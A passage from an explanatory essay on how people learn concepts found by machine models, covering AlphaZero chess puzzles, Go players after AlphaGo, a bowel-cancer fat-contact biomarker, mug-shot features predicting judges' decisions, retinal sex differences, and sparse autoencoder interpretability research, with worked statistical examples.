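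A bigger problem is the lack of a comparison group, which Michie's definition uses to separate teaching from practice. The players might have improved because they got used to the puzzles, or because they realised that the answer was usually something strange. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility but argue that it is less likely with players of this standard, who look for hidden ideas all the time. That is reasonable, but the first player's rise from zero to five is hard to interpret without knowing how someone who had studied unrelated AlphaZero lines would have done.

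The researchers did run this comparison on the student networks. Networks trained on examples of a concept also improved on random positions, and by more than networks trained on random positions. So part of what they learned was useful beyond the concept, and the same may be true of the grandmasters.

The researchers marked a move correct if AlphaZero would have played it. AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, so a move that matches its choice is usually good. But some positions have two equally good moves, and a player could lose a point for choosing the other one. A player could also gain points just by learning AlphaZero's habits. The four separately trained versions of AlphaZero differed on the Ruy Lopez, so the mark for the same answer would have depended on which version the researchers used.

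Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and a proof of concept, which seems right. The results make it more likely than not that the players learned something from AlphaZero's lines, but they don't show what the players learned.

### New concepts or new weights?

The players may have learned to give different weights to ideas they already had. Suppose a player scores a move by adding the change in material (the value of the pieces), with a weight of 3, to the change in space, with a weight of 1. A sacrifice that loses 3 units of material and gains 2 of space scores −9 + 2 = −7, so the player rejects it. Another player who uses the same two concepts, but gives material a weight of 1 and space a weight of 3, scores the move −3 + 6 = 3 and plays it.

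Schut and colleagues suggest that much of the difference between AlphaZero and human players is of this sort. AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. In one of their examples, most players would continue an attack near the enemy king by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back and regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep its advantage. Every element of this plan has a name in ordinary chess teaching. The researchers also graphed how the concept behind the bishop puzzle relates to known concepts, and found links to space and to recapturing pieces.

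McGrath and colleagues had earlier found strong correspondences between many human chess concepts and AlphaZero's internal representations, which makes this explanation more plausible. Schut and colleagues also use "superhuman knowledge" to mean new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, as well as knowledge that people lack.

But a concept can be new even if all its parts are old. In chess, a fork is a move that attacks two pieces at once. A beginner who understands attacking still has to learn to see forks, and plays better afterward. If AlphaZero's concepts are combinations of this kind, it would be unfair to dismiss them as new weights.

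An experiment could separate the two explanations by testing people on AlphaZero's puzzles for concepts they haven't studied. People who have merely learned to care less about material should improve on nearly all the puzzles, including these, while people who have learned a specific concept should improve mainly on puzzles that involve it. The missing comparison group would therefore have been useful here too.

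The grandmasters' moves are some evidence that they could use the concepts, but nobody tested whether they could tell where each one applied. A player might have found every right move without noticing that the puzzles shared a concept. A more direct test would mix new examples of a concept with similar positions where it doesn't apply, and ask the players to sort them.

### Go after AlphaGo

Go players have been learning from machines on a much larger scale since 2016. The most famous lesson came from move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. It was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, one of AlphaGo's creators, as explaining that players learn from an early age to make this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Silver says players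 now accept the idea as part of Go knowledge. They already had the concept of a shoulder hit, so this is a clear case of learning to use an old concept in a new place.

Silver also describes how AlphaGo Zero learned standard corner sequences, called joseki, over 40 days of training. It first rediscovered the ones that people play, then replaced some of them with sequences that nobody knew. Top players have since studied and adopted these new sequences. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* records that Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go" after he lost to a version of AlphaGo in 2017.

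Several studies have measured whether people's play improved. *Computers and chess masters* summarises research by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of moves was fairly stable until a free deep-learning program came out in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off in less than two years, at a gain of about two points. Younger players improved much more than older ones.

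Other things might have changed in those years, but a natural experiment makes the programs the most likely cause. Shin and colleagues found that players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software, didn't improve significantly, while players with access did.

In a larger 2023 study, Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have chosen, and a smaller gap meant a better decision. The researchers also counted how often players made moves that had not appeared before in the same sequence of play. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that Shin and colleagues found that the quality of moves and innovation in openings both increased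 markedly between 2018 and 2021. Novel moves also became associated with better decisions after the new programs arrived.

This is much stronger evidence than the chess study that people can benefit from what a machine has found, but it is weaker evidence that they understand it. If a professional memorises a program's favourite opening and plays it, the moves score well because the program rates them highly. They also count as novel if no person has played them before. Copying could therefore raise both measures even if the player didn't know why the moves were good. The program's ratings are also an imperfect standard, since superhuman Go programs have weaknesses that people can exploit.

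*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes how researchers replayed Go matches from the last 300 years and found that people had gradually come to choose the same moves as a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The agreement then rose steeply after such a program became public in 2017. The gradual rise shows that people were finding some of these moves for themselves, but the steep rise suggests that they began to copy solutions from machines and keep using them, much as they had always learned from one another.

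Copying and understanding are hard to tell apart in ordinary games, because a player who begins by imitating a move may work out its purpose later. Memorised sequences help most in the opening, before the opponent does something unexpected, so play after that point would be a better test of understanding. Someone who understands why a shoulder hit on the fifth line works should also recognise positions where it would be a mistake, including ones that closely resemble the position in which AlphaGo played it.

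## How does a machine's category become one that scientists can see and measure?

Scientists can use a machine's category once they can recognise its members without the machine and show that it still predicts something in new cases. Go players have trouble meeting this standard because another program usually evaluates their moves. Medicine has an independent check, since a patient's survival doesn't depend on a machine's prediction. A well-documented example is the category from the bowel cancer study, clumps of tumour cells beside fat. Since 2021, researchers have taught it to pathologists, tested it on patients in another country and compared it with a similar category that people found on their own.

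### From a risk score to a patch of tissue

Chemotherapy after surgery helps only a small share of patients whose bowel cancer has not reached the lymph nodes, and its side effects can be serious, so doctors want to know who is at high risk. Wulczyn and colleagues used slides from 3,652 patients to develop a network that predicts death from the cancer. They then tested it on two groups from the same Austrian archive, totaling 1,977 other patients.

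The predictions were useful but far from perfect. In pairs of patients where one died of the cancer within five years and the other didn't, the network gave the one who died a higher risk score about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

To find out what the scores depended on, the researchers tried to reproduce them from things that doctors already record, such as the depth of the tumour and the number of affected lymph nodes. They measured success with R², the share of the variation in the scores that a set of features explains:

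R² = 1 − (squared error using the features) / (squared error from always guessing the average)

Suppose four patients have scores of 1, 2, 4 and 5. Guessing the average, 3, for every patient gives a total squared error of 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10. If a formula based on known features predicts 2, 2, 4 and 4, its total squared error is 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 2, and R² is 1 − 2/10 = 80%.

The features that doctors already record explained only 18% of the variation in the survival network's risk scores. The 200 clusters of tissue patches explained 73% in one test group and 80% in the other, and the best ten clusters explained about 60%. A separate network produced these clusters, so although they vary with the risk scores, the survival network may not use them. It could be using something else that tends to appear in the same patches.

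The patches in one cluster had an average risk score of 2.76, far above the next highest cluster's average of 0.97. Among features pathologists already knew, the highest average was 1.03, for tumour cells inside blood or lymph vessels. Wulczyn and colleagues named the top-scoring cluster the tumour adipose feature, after the medical word for fat.

Tumour cells beside fat predicted survival even among patients whose tumours were all in the same depth category. This comparison was needed because much of the fat lies outside the muscle of the bowel wall, so tumour cells beside fat might just mean that the tumour has grown deep, which doctors already record.

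### Learning to spot it

Five of the study's authors, two of them tissue pathologists, tried to learn the category from examples. Each looked at 50 patches from the cluster, half nearest its centre and half chosen at random. They then practised on another 50 patches and saw the algorithm's answers afterwards. Finally, they sorted 200 new patches, half of them from the cluster.

The two pathologists agreed with the algorithm on 87% and 90.5% of these patches, and the other three people on 90%, 93% and 95.5%. Training in tissue pathology gave no obvious advantage, though five people are too few to say much.

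Unlike the chess grandmasters, the participants had to recognise both where the category applied and where it didn't. The algorithm supplied the right answers, so their scores show that people can learn the machine's category, but not that a doctor could learn anything about a patient from people's judgements of it.

### 258 patients in Italy

*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) tested whether pathologists could recognize such a feature themselves. Two pathologists in Monza prepared by studying example patches from an earlier study and discussing practice cases. They then examined slides from 258 colon cancer patients through ordinary microscopes, without knowing the patients' outcomes. They found no sign of the feature in 138 patients. It appeared in one place in 26 patients and in several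 places in 31, and it was widespread in 63.

Before they discussed their disagreements, the pathologists had given the same one of these four grades to 72% of the patients. On the simpler question of whether the feature was widespread, they agreed on 90%. Two people can agree often by luck, especially when one answer is much more common, so researchers also report kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

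If each pathologist called a fifth of the cases widespread, both would say "widespread" by chance in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases and "not widespread" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, for a chance agreement of 68%. Observed agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69, the value L'Imperio and colleagues reported. They cite kappas of only 0.23 to 0.28 on standard slides for tumour cells inside vessels, a feature that pathologists have recorded for decades.

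The feature also predicted survival, but only in its widespread form. The usual measure is the hazard ratio, which compares two groups' death rates among patients still alive. If 1% of the surviving patients in one group die in a given month, a hazard ratio of 1.87 means that about 1.87% of the survivors in the other group die that month. The hazard ratios here compare patients who had each grade of the feature with patients who didn't have it, after adjusting for cancer stage.

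| Amount of the feature | Hazard ratio, death from any cause (95% interval) | Hazard ratio, death from the cancer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| One place | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
| Several places | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
| Widespread | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

After four years, 34 of the 63 patients with the widespread form (54%) had died, compared with 60 of the other 195 (31%).

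L'Imperio and colleagues say that the risk depends on the quantity of the feature. The results in the table look more like a threshold, since smaller amounts showed no association with risk. But the intervals are wide, so the study could have missed a modest effect of those smaller amounts.

Before the main analysis, the researchers decided to count the feature as present if it was widespread or appeared in several places. This yes-or-no score grouped 31 patients at ordinary risk with the 63 at higher risk. The hazard ratio for death from any cause fell to 1.55, which was still statistically significant. For death from the cancer it was 1.86, with a P value of 0.07. This means that if the feature made no difference, a result at least this strong would occur about 7% of the time, above the conventional limit of 5%. Only 36 patients had died of the cancer, so the study had little power to detect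 a difference in those deaths.

### The same pattern, found by eye

Meanwhile, pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, had described a very similar pattern after looking at slides themselves. They called it SARIFA, short for Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas. A tumour is SARIFA-positive if, in at least one spot along its advancing edge, a tumour gland or a group of five or more tumour cells touches fat cells, with no inflammation or scar-like tissue in between.

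Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, checked how far the two categories overlap. They examined 175 patches from the algorithm's cluster and found SARIFA in 117 (67%). It was present in all 25 patches nearest the cluster's centre, but in only 16 of 25 chosen at random. None of the 125 patches from outside the cluster showed it. SARIFA thus seems to be a smaller category inside the machine's category, close to its centre.

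Of the 58 patches that didn't fit, many had a band of other tissue between the tumour and the fat. In some, only mucus from the tumour touched the fat, and in others the supposed tumour cells were inflammation or small knots of nerve tissue. A pathologist would call these last patches mistakes, but they still meet the standard of k-means, which assigns each patch to the nearest centre.

Reitsam and colleagues examined whether the difference between SARIFA and the machine's feature matters to patients, using 207 tumours from an American collection. Of these, 69 had SARIFA. Another 45 had tumour cells close to fat but not touching it, so they showed only the machine's feature. The remaining 93 had neither feature, and patients with these tumours did not survive significantly longer than the 45 with only the machine's feature. Reitsam and colleagues conclude that direct contact probably accounts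 for most of the difference in survival.

If they are right, the category should narrow from "tumour cells near fat" to "tumour cells touching fat". The narrower category would also be easier to use, since nobody has defined how close to fat a cell must be to count as near. Gene activity supports the change. Sixty genes were more active in the tumours with SARIFA than in those with only the machine's feature, and several of them help cells handle fat.

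The survival evidence for the change is weaker than it looks. The group had only 45 patients, and they did tend to die somewhat sooner (P = 0.22). The reviewers also counted any amount of the machine's feature as present. In Monza, patients with small amounts did no worse than patients with none, so a group with many such patients might show no difference even if contact were irrelevant.

Scientists could therefore refine the category by whether the tumour touches fat or by how much of the machine's feature it has. The evidence favours contact with fat, because a single spot of it makes a tumour SARIFA-positive and these patients do worse, whereas a single spot of the machine's feature made no difference in Monza. But a tumour with the feature all over it probably touches fat somewhere, so the two are hard to separate without recording both in a large group of patients.

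The overlap between what the network found and what pathologists noticed without it is good evidence that the pattern is real, because pathologists would be unlikely to notice an accident of one network's training. *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers*, a review by SARIFA's discoverers, mentions another network whose heat maps also highlighted fat cells close to tumour cells. The overlap also shows that people could find the category without a machine. Pathologists had the slides and could have noticed the pattern decades earlier.

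### Tests since then

Most of the later research has tested SARIFA. The first group outside its discoverers' circle to do so was Tapiainen, Sirniö and colleagues (2025), in *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA), tumour immune microenvironment, and survival*. They studied 1,876 Finnish patients in two cohorts and found hazard ratios for death from bowel cancer of 1.75 and 2.09, after adjusting for stage and other known risks. Eight people also judged the same 30 cases independently, and their agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.80. In *Stroma areactive invasion front areas (SARIFA) in 1,298 pT3/pT4 colorectal cancers*, Foersch, Harb and colleagues (2025) likewise found that SARIFA was a strong predictor in patients with deeper tumours from several German centres.

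Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, combined seven cohorts with 5,932 patients and found a hazard ratio of 1.77 for death from the cancer, with an interval of 1.55 to 2.01. They now prefer the name "tumour–adipocyte contact", which describes what a pathologist should look for. The results agree closely across countries, although two of the four authors helped to develop SARIFA, all the studies were retrospective, and there were too few of them to check whether disappointing results had gone unpublished.

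This success mainly supports the human definition. All the SARIFA studies use a yes-or-no score for contact, so they don't test the four grades from Monza, and the evidence for those grades still comes largely from 258 patients.

### Mug shots and judges

The bowel cancer researchers already had a cluster and could show people its members. Economists have instead tried to extract a category from a network by altering its inputs.

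Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) trained a network to predict these decisions in a North Carolina county using only the pixels of the defendant's mug shot.

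Such a network isn't very accurate. Shown one defendant whom a judge jailed and one whom a judge released, it would correctly identify the jailed one about 62.5% of the time. But judges' decisions are hard to predict from any information, and the face alone accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the variation that the researchers could predict. The detention rate was 20.4 percentage points higher in the quarter of defendants with the highest predicted chance of detention than in the quarter with the lowest. The difference between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points.

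Age, sex, race, skin colour and the facial traits that psychologists had studied, such as attractiveness, together explained 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions. As with the bowel cancer scores, most of the variation had no familiar explanation.

The researchers used a program that generates faces. They started with one face and altered it to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail as much as possible, while changing little else. This gave them pairs of artificial faces that differed mainly in the features that affected the network's prediction. Comparing real mug shots wouldn't have helped much, because any two faces differ in dozens of irrelevant ways.

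The researchers paid people online to guess which face in each pair had the higher prediction, and told them the answers as they went. They did this instead of describing the differences themselves because a researcher who stares at such pairs may read ideas into them, as people do with inkblots. The participants' accuracy began a little above 50% and rose to nearly 70%. They then wrote down what they thought the difference was, and according to Bocconi University, over 30% identified the same thing, which the researchers called "well-groomed".

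A different group then rated real mug shots for grooming, and their ratings correlated with the network's predictions. This check matters because a word that fits artificial faces might not fit real ones. The researchers next made new pairs of artificial faces that did not differ in grooming, and participants named a second feature, "heavy-faced", meaning a wider or rounder face.

Judges released well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants more often. Detention rates differed between the top and bottom quarters of defendants by 5.5 percentage points for grooming and 7 points for heavy faces. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known about either pattern.

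Ludwig and Mullainathan ran an experiment in which volunteers played the judge and saw criminal records beside randomly altered faces. The volunteers were more likely to jail someone whose altered face looked less groomed or less heavy. The experiment shows that appearance can sway such a decision, at least for people who aren't judges. Ludwig and Mullainathan don't claim to have shown that these features cause judges to jail people.

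The concept "well-groomed" was already familiar, and the discovery was that it predicts a judge's decision. Ludwig and Mullainathan accept that their procedure can't produce a wholly new concept, because participants need words for what they see.

### Men's and women's retinas

In 2021 Edward Korot and colleagues reported that a neural network could tell a patient's sex from photographs of the back of the eye, where eye doctors knew of no visible difference between the sexes. The network was about 87% accurate, or 79% on photographs from a different source. Ludwig and Mullainathan mention this as an unexpected finding that falls short of a hypothesis, because a correct prediction doesn't show what in the eye is different.

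In 2023, Parsa Delavari and colleagues trained their own network to tell male from female eyes in photographs of the retina. They studied heat maps of the areas that most affected its answers and listed 14 possible differences between the sexes. They measured all 14 in a new set of photographs, and nine showed a significant difference. When they measured those nine in another new set, five again showed a significant difference. In male eyes, the blood vessels were longer, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of one part of the retina, and the area around the optic nerve was darker.

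If none of the 14 differences were real, fewer than one would pass a test at the 5% level on average, so nine passes are far more than chance would produce. One round of testing isn't enough, though, because four differences failed the second time.

The researchers then taught the features to 26 eye doctors. Before the training, the doctors were no better than chance at telling sex from the photographs, and no better than people with no medical expertise. Afterward they did clearly better. The skill has little use in a clinic, where the doctor can see the patient, but it is a good test of teaching because the right answers are known.

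The five differences between eyes are real, but the eye study didn't establish that the network relies on them. The mug-shot study, by contrast, checked its named features against both the network's predictions and the judges' decisions.

### Six steps

The three projects followed much the same procedure.

| Step | Bowel cancer | Mug shots | Retinas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict | Death from the cancer | Judges' decisions | Sex |
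| Isolate | Find the cluster with the highest risk scores | Alter faces to shift the prediction | Map the areas that affect the answer |
| Display | Typical and random patches | Pairs of artificial faces | Heat maps |
| Name | Tumour adipose feature | Well-groomed, heavy-faced | Longer vessels and four others |
| Teach | Examples, then practice with feedback | Guessing with feedback | Training for eye doctors |
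| Retest | New patients in another country | New people rate real mug shots | Two new sets of photographs |

People can learn to recognize a difference before they try to name it, as the online participants did when they learned to pick the right face. This was sensible because their guesses gave some evidence that they had noticed something real.

Researchers can use other methods instead of the ones in the table. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes how economists picked out the games where an algorithm predicted people's choices correctly and the best economic theory didn't, then looked for what those games had in common. Researchers can also look inside the network, as one group did with a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from a blood test.

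Retesting is the easiest step for researchers to skimp on. Many proposed subtypes of disease have failed when they looked for them in new patients. Slides from another country are a stronger test than new photographs from the same clinic. By this standard, the bowel cancer work is the strongest of the three studies and the mug-shot study is the weakest, because all its decisions came from one county.

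### What a name leaves out

A name usually describes only part of what the model computed. When defendants were ranked by the network's whole prediction, the top and bottom quarters differed by 20.4 percentage points, compared with 5.5 when ranked by grooming and 7 by heavy faces. All 200 tissue clusters together left 20 to 27% of the variation in the bowel cancer scores unexplained. In *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, Reitsam, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that another survival network gave much higher risk scores to tumours with SARIFA, but SARIFA, lymph nodes and tumour depth together explained only 29.6% of the variation in those scores.

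A category can capture only part of a network's score and still predict patients' survival nearly as well. Wulczyn and colleagues also ranked their patients by the share of each patient's tumour patches that belonged to the fat cluster. This ranking put a patient who died ahead of one who survived 66% of the time in one test group and 68% in the other, compared with 70% and 69% for the whole network. Some of the part of the score that the cluster didn't capture may therefore have been noise. The comparison slightly favours the cluster, because the researchers picked it out by studying the scores of these same patients.

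A computer produced that number, and more detail is lost when people do the measuring. The algorithm gives a percentage, which the Monza pathologists replaced with four grades and then with a yes or no, at which point their result was no longer significant. People also measure a different unit. The algorithm sorts squares of tissue about half a millimetre across, each containing hundreds of cells, while a pathologist looking for SARIFA checks whether particular cells touch.

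Naming a category lets people connect it to what they already know. Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that someone who learns that skin colour affects judges can ask whether it affects the police too, and whether the effect is smaller at night, when skin colour is harder to see. A risk score alone would not lead them to these questions. Similarly, once pathologists had described tumour cells touching fat, they could look for genes that handle fat.

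People can also learn a category from examples, as those who sorted the tissue patches did. But a category without a name is harder to pass on, because each new group of learners needs the examples and the machine's answers. Two pathologists who disagree about SARIFA can check whether the tumour touches the fat, but without a description they would have to consult the machine.

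## Can categories be read from a model's internal workings?

Researchers can find patterns inside a model and name many of them, but no method produces a complete or unique list of the model's categories. The studies of tumours, mug shots and retinas compared a network's predictions with features of its inputs. Looking inside the model could reveal more, because it may use categories that nobody thought to look for. The most popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder. In one medical case, one led researchers to a property of blood samples that people could already measure but had neglected in Alzheimer's research.

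### Splitting a representation into features

A single unit in a neural network often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers can't match each unit to one concept. A common explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have units, with each concept as a direction in the space of unit activations, and that these directions overlap. The overlap causes little confusion as long as only a few concepts apply to any one input.

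A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to undo this overlap. It takes in an internal representation, *x*, from a model that someone has already trained. The first half, the encoder, turns *x* into a much longer list, *f*, in which nearly every number is zero. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild *x* from *f*. Each position in the long list is a feature. A feature has a fixed direction, and the number at its position, called its activation, is the amount of that direction that goes into the rebuilt version, x̂. Training adjusts both halves to lower this loss over many inputs:

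loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the activations, which are never negative, so it penalises solutions that use many features. Researchers choose λ, which sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy.

For example, suppose a representation has two numbers and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the representation (5, 4) in two ways:

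5 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) = (5, 4), with a total activation of 9

2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4), with a total activation of 7

Both solutions reconstruct the input exactly, so only the second term of the loss matters. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.9 for the first solution and 0.7 for the second. Training therefore favours the second, which splits the representation into two active features and leaves the feature (0, 1) at zero. If (1, 0) were active on pictures of snow and (0.6, 0.8) on pictures of dogs, we could describe this input as a dog in the snow.

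Real autoencoders are much larger. In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) split lists of 320 numbers into 10,240 features. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations.

### Where the labels come from

A feature has no name at first. Someone can label it by looking at the inputs that activate it most and guessing what they have in common, but with thousands of features, researchers usually give this job to a language model. To test a label, they ask a language model to use it to predict which other passages activate the feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested each label on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that didn't. In biology, databases of known protein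 parts and functions can supply the labels instead.

As with a linear probe, a high score doesn't show that the model uses the feature. Researchers have to test that separately, by changing the feature's activation.

### Nine features for Alzheimer's disease

Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the blood. The company Prima Mente trained a model called Pleiades on such fragments and other DNA. The training data also recorded methylation, the chemical tags on DNA that help control which genes are active. Prima Mente then trained a classifier to detect Alzheimer's disease from Pleiades's representations of blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

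Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting AI models, examined this system in 2026 and reported the results in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. Its researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on Pleiades's last layer and estimated how much a small change in each feature would alter the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked the length of the DNA fragments. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's.

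They then tested fragment length without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of length, such as the average and the share of short fragments, for 354 regions of the genome. This gave 2,478 candidates, which they narrowed to the 11 that stayed useful when they resampled the 81 people. They combined these 11 in a simple formula and tried it on 25 people from a separate study, who differed in age and in how they had been diagnosed.

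The researchers measured success with AUROC, the same comparison of pairs as in the bowel cancer and mug-shot studies. For example, if three patients score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two healthy people score 0.5 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one patient and one healthy person. The patient scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5.

| What the formula used | AUROC on 25 new people (95% interval) |
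|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 (0.56–0.95) |
| Methylation | 0.55 (0.29–0.79) |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 (0.31–0.78) |
| All three | 0.84 (0.66–0.97) |

Fragment length did better than guessing, but its interval overlaps heavily with methylation's, so 25 people are too few to show which is the better guide. The researchers also tested their final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where it scored 0.51, which suggests it doesn't just respond to brain disease in general.

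Biologists already measured fragment length, and cancer researchers were using it to look for tumours. The model drew attention to a neglected quantity, much as the mug-shot study found a new use for the familiar concept "well-groomed". The features were less tidy than the human concept, because nine of them corresponded to this single quantity. When the researchers plotted Pleiades's representations, fragments of increasing length lay along a U-shaped curve. A sparse autoencoder has to cover a curve with several straight directions, which may explain the number of features.

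Both companies stood to gain from a good result, since Prima Mente had built the model and Goodfire's business is interpretation. When Goodfire announced a separate collaboration with the Mayo Clinic, which has a financial interest in the technology, it said that genomics models may capture patterns "beyond current human understanding". The Alzheimer's result falls short of that. Goodfire openly acknowledges that the samples were few and came from a narrow population, and that fragment length might reflect the method of data collection rather than the disease. Validation in larger groups is under way.

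The formula doesn't explain how Pleiades works, either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that reproduces a network's outputs from one whose intermediate steps also match the network's. The researchers tested their formula against diagnoses, so its success doesn't depend on matching Pleiades's outputs or its intermediate steps. Doctors could therefore rely on fragment length even if the account of Pleiades turned out to be wrong.

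### Proteins and hidden viruses

Protein models learn by filling in missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) found that up to 2,548 features in a single layer of one such model matched known biological concepts, including the sites where other molecules attach. They also found coherent features that matched nothing in the databases they used. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* (2026) presents a newer model with about 16,000 features, each with a written summary.

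Some features are good enough to use as detectors. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, has a feature that its developers linked to prophages, which are viruses whose DNA has become part of a bacterium's. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested this feature and found that its signal was clean in some genomes but noisy in others. The feature's average score was 0.636, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is good considering that nobody had taught Evo 2 what a prophage is, but people who know what they are looking for can do slightly better by training a classifier. One trained on Evo 2's representations to find prophages scored 0.680.

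*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) defends sparse autoencoders by distinguishing between working with known concepts and discovering unknown ones. Sparse autoencoders often perform worse than simpler tools when people already have the concept, but those tools need labelled examples, which nobody can provide for an unknown concept. This is a good reason to use autoencoders for discovery. But people using them this way usually have no list of right answers to check against, so it matters whether different autoencoders find the same things.

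### Larger dictionaries

Researchers call an autoencoder's set of features its dictionary, and they have to choose its size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for the same layer of GPT-2, an early language model. They counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity between their directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no match in the dictionary half its size. Adding such features to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstructions, so it had been missing information. For example, it had no feature for the phrase "make sure".

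A larger dictionary isn't just a more complete version of a smaller one, however. Suppose (1, 0) stands for blue and (0, 1) for square. A dictionary with only these two features needs a total activation of 7 to rebuild (3, 4). With room for a third feature, "blue square", at (0.6, 0.8), it needs only 5. The sparsity penalty therefore rewards a compound feature that adds no information. (The cosine between "square" and "blue square" here is 0.8, so the two would count as a match.)

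Leask and colleagues found such compounds by training a second autoencoder on the directions in a large dictionary. This autoencoder split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. The splits were approximate, capturing only about 55% of the variation in the directions.

Leask and colleagues conclude that people should choose a size to suit the task, and are unsure whether a single correct set of units exists. The choice resembles picking the number of groups in k-means, where the right number also depends on the purpose.

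### Different starting points

Even with the size fixed, the features depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data from the same model, changing only the random starting weights. Two autoencoders trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared only 30% of them. For a smaller model, two runs shared 42%, and about 35% of the features from a typical run appeared in none of eight other runs.

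Many of the unshared features still made sense. One run produced a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. The other run had no similar feature. A single autoencoder will therefore probably miss some meaningful features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not as a list of what the model really uses.

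One reply from defenders is that better design improves consistency between runs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, reached a consistency of 0.80, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

The other reply is that the unstable features matter less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that an average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Paulo and Belrose found much lower figures, partly because they used larger dictionaries and required a match in both the encoder and the decoder. Removing the features that reappeared in nearly every run damaged the reconstructions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features mostly tracked things like punctuation and fragments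 of words.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs covered much the same region of the representation. Each run's features seem to divide that region along different axes, as a model can describe the same pictures using size and brightness or two mixtures of those properties.

This is reassuring about most of what a language model does, but less so about discovery. Unstable features were active on about 0.18% of the text, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and a new scientific category could easily be rare too. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether rare features are recovered, using artificial data whose true features they knew. They packed 3,200 features, some much rarer than others, into lists of 100 numbers. Three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost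 all of them common, even though the reconstructions captured 71% of the variation. The fourth recovered 43% of the features.

Goodfire used one of the three weaker autoencoder designs on Pleiades. The result for fragment length doesn't depend on the autoencoder, because the researchers tested length separately on new people. But the autoencoder could have missed other, rarer signals in the blood.

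### Good labels for random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied sparse autoencoders to language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Such a model has learned nothing about language. Yet in many of their tests, particularly with larger models, the labels for the random model's features scored about as well as the labels for a trained model's features.

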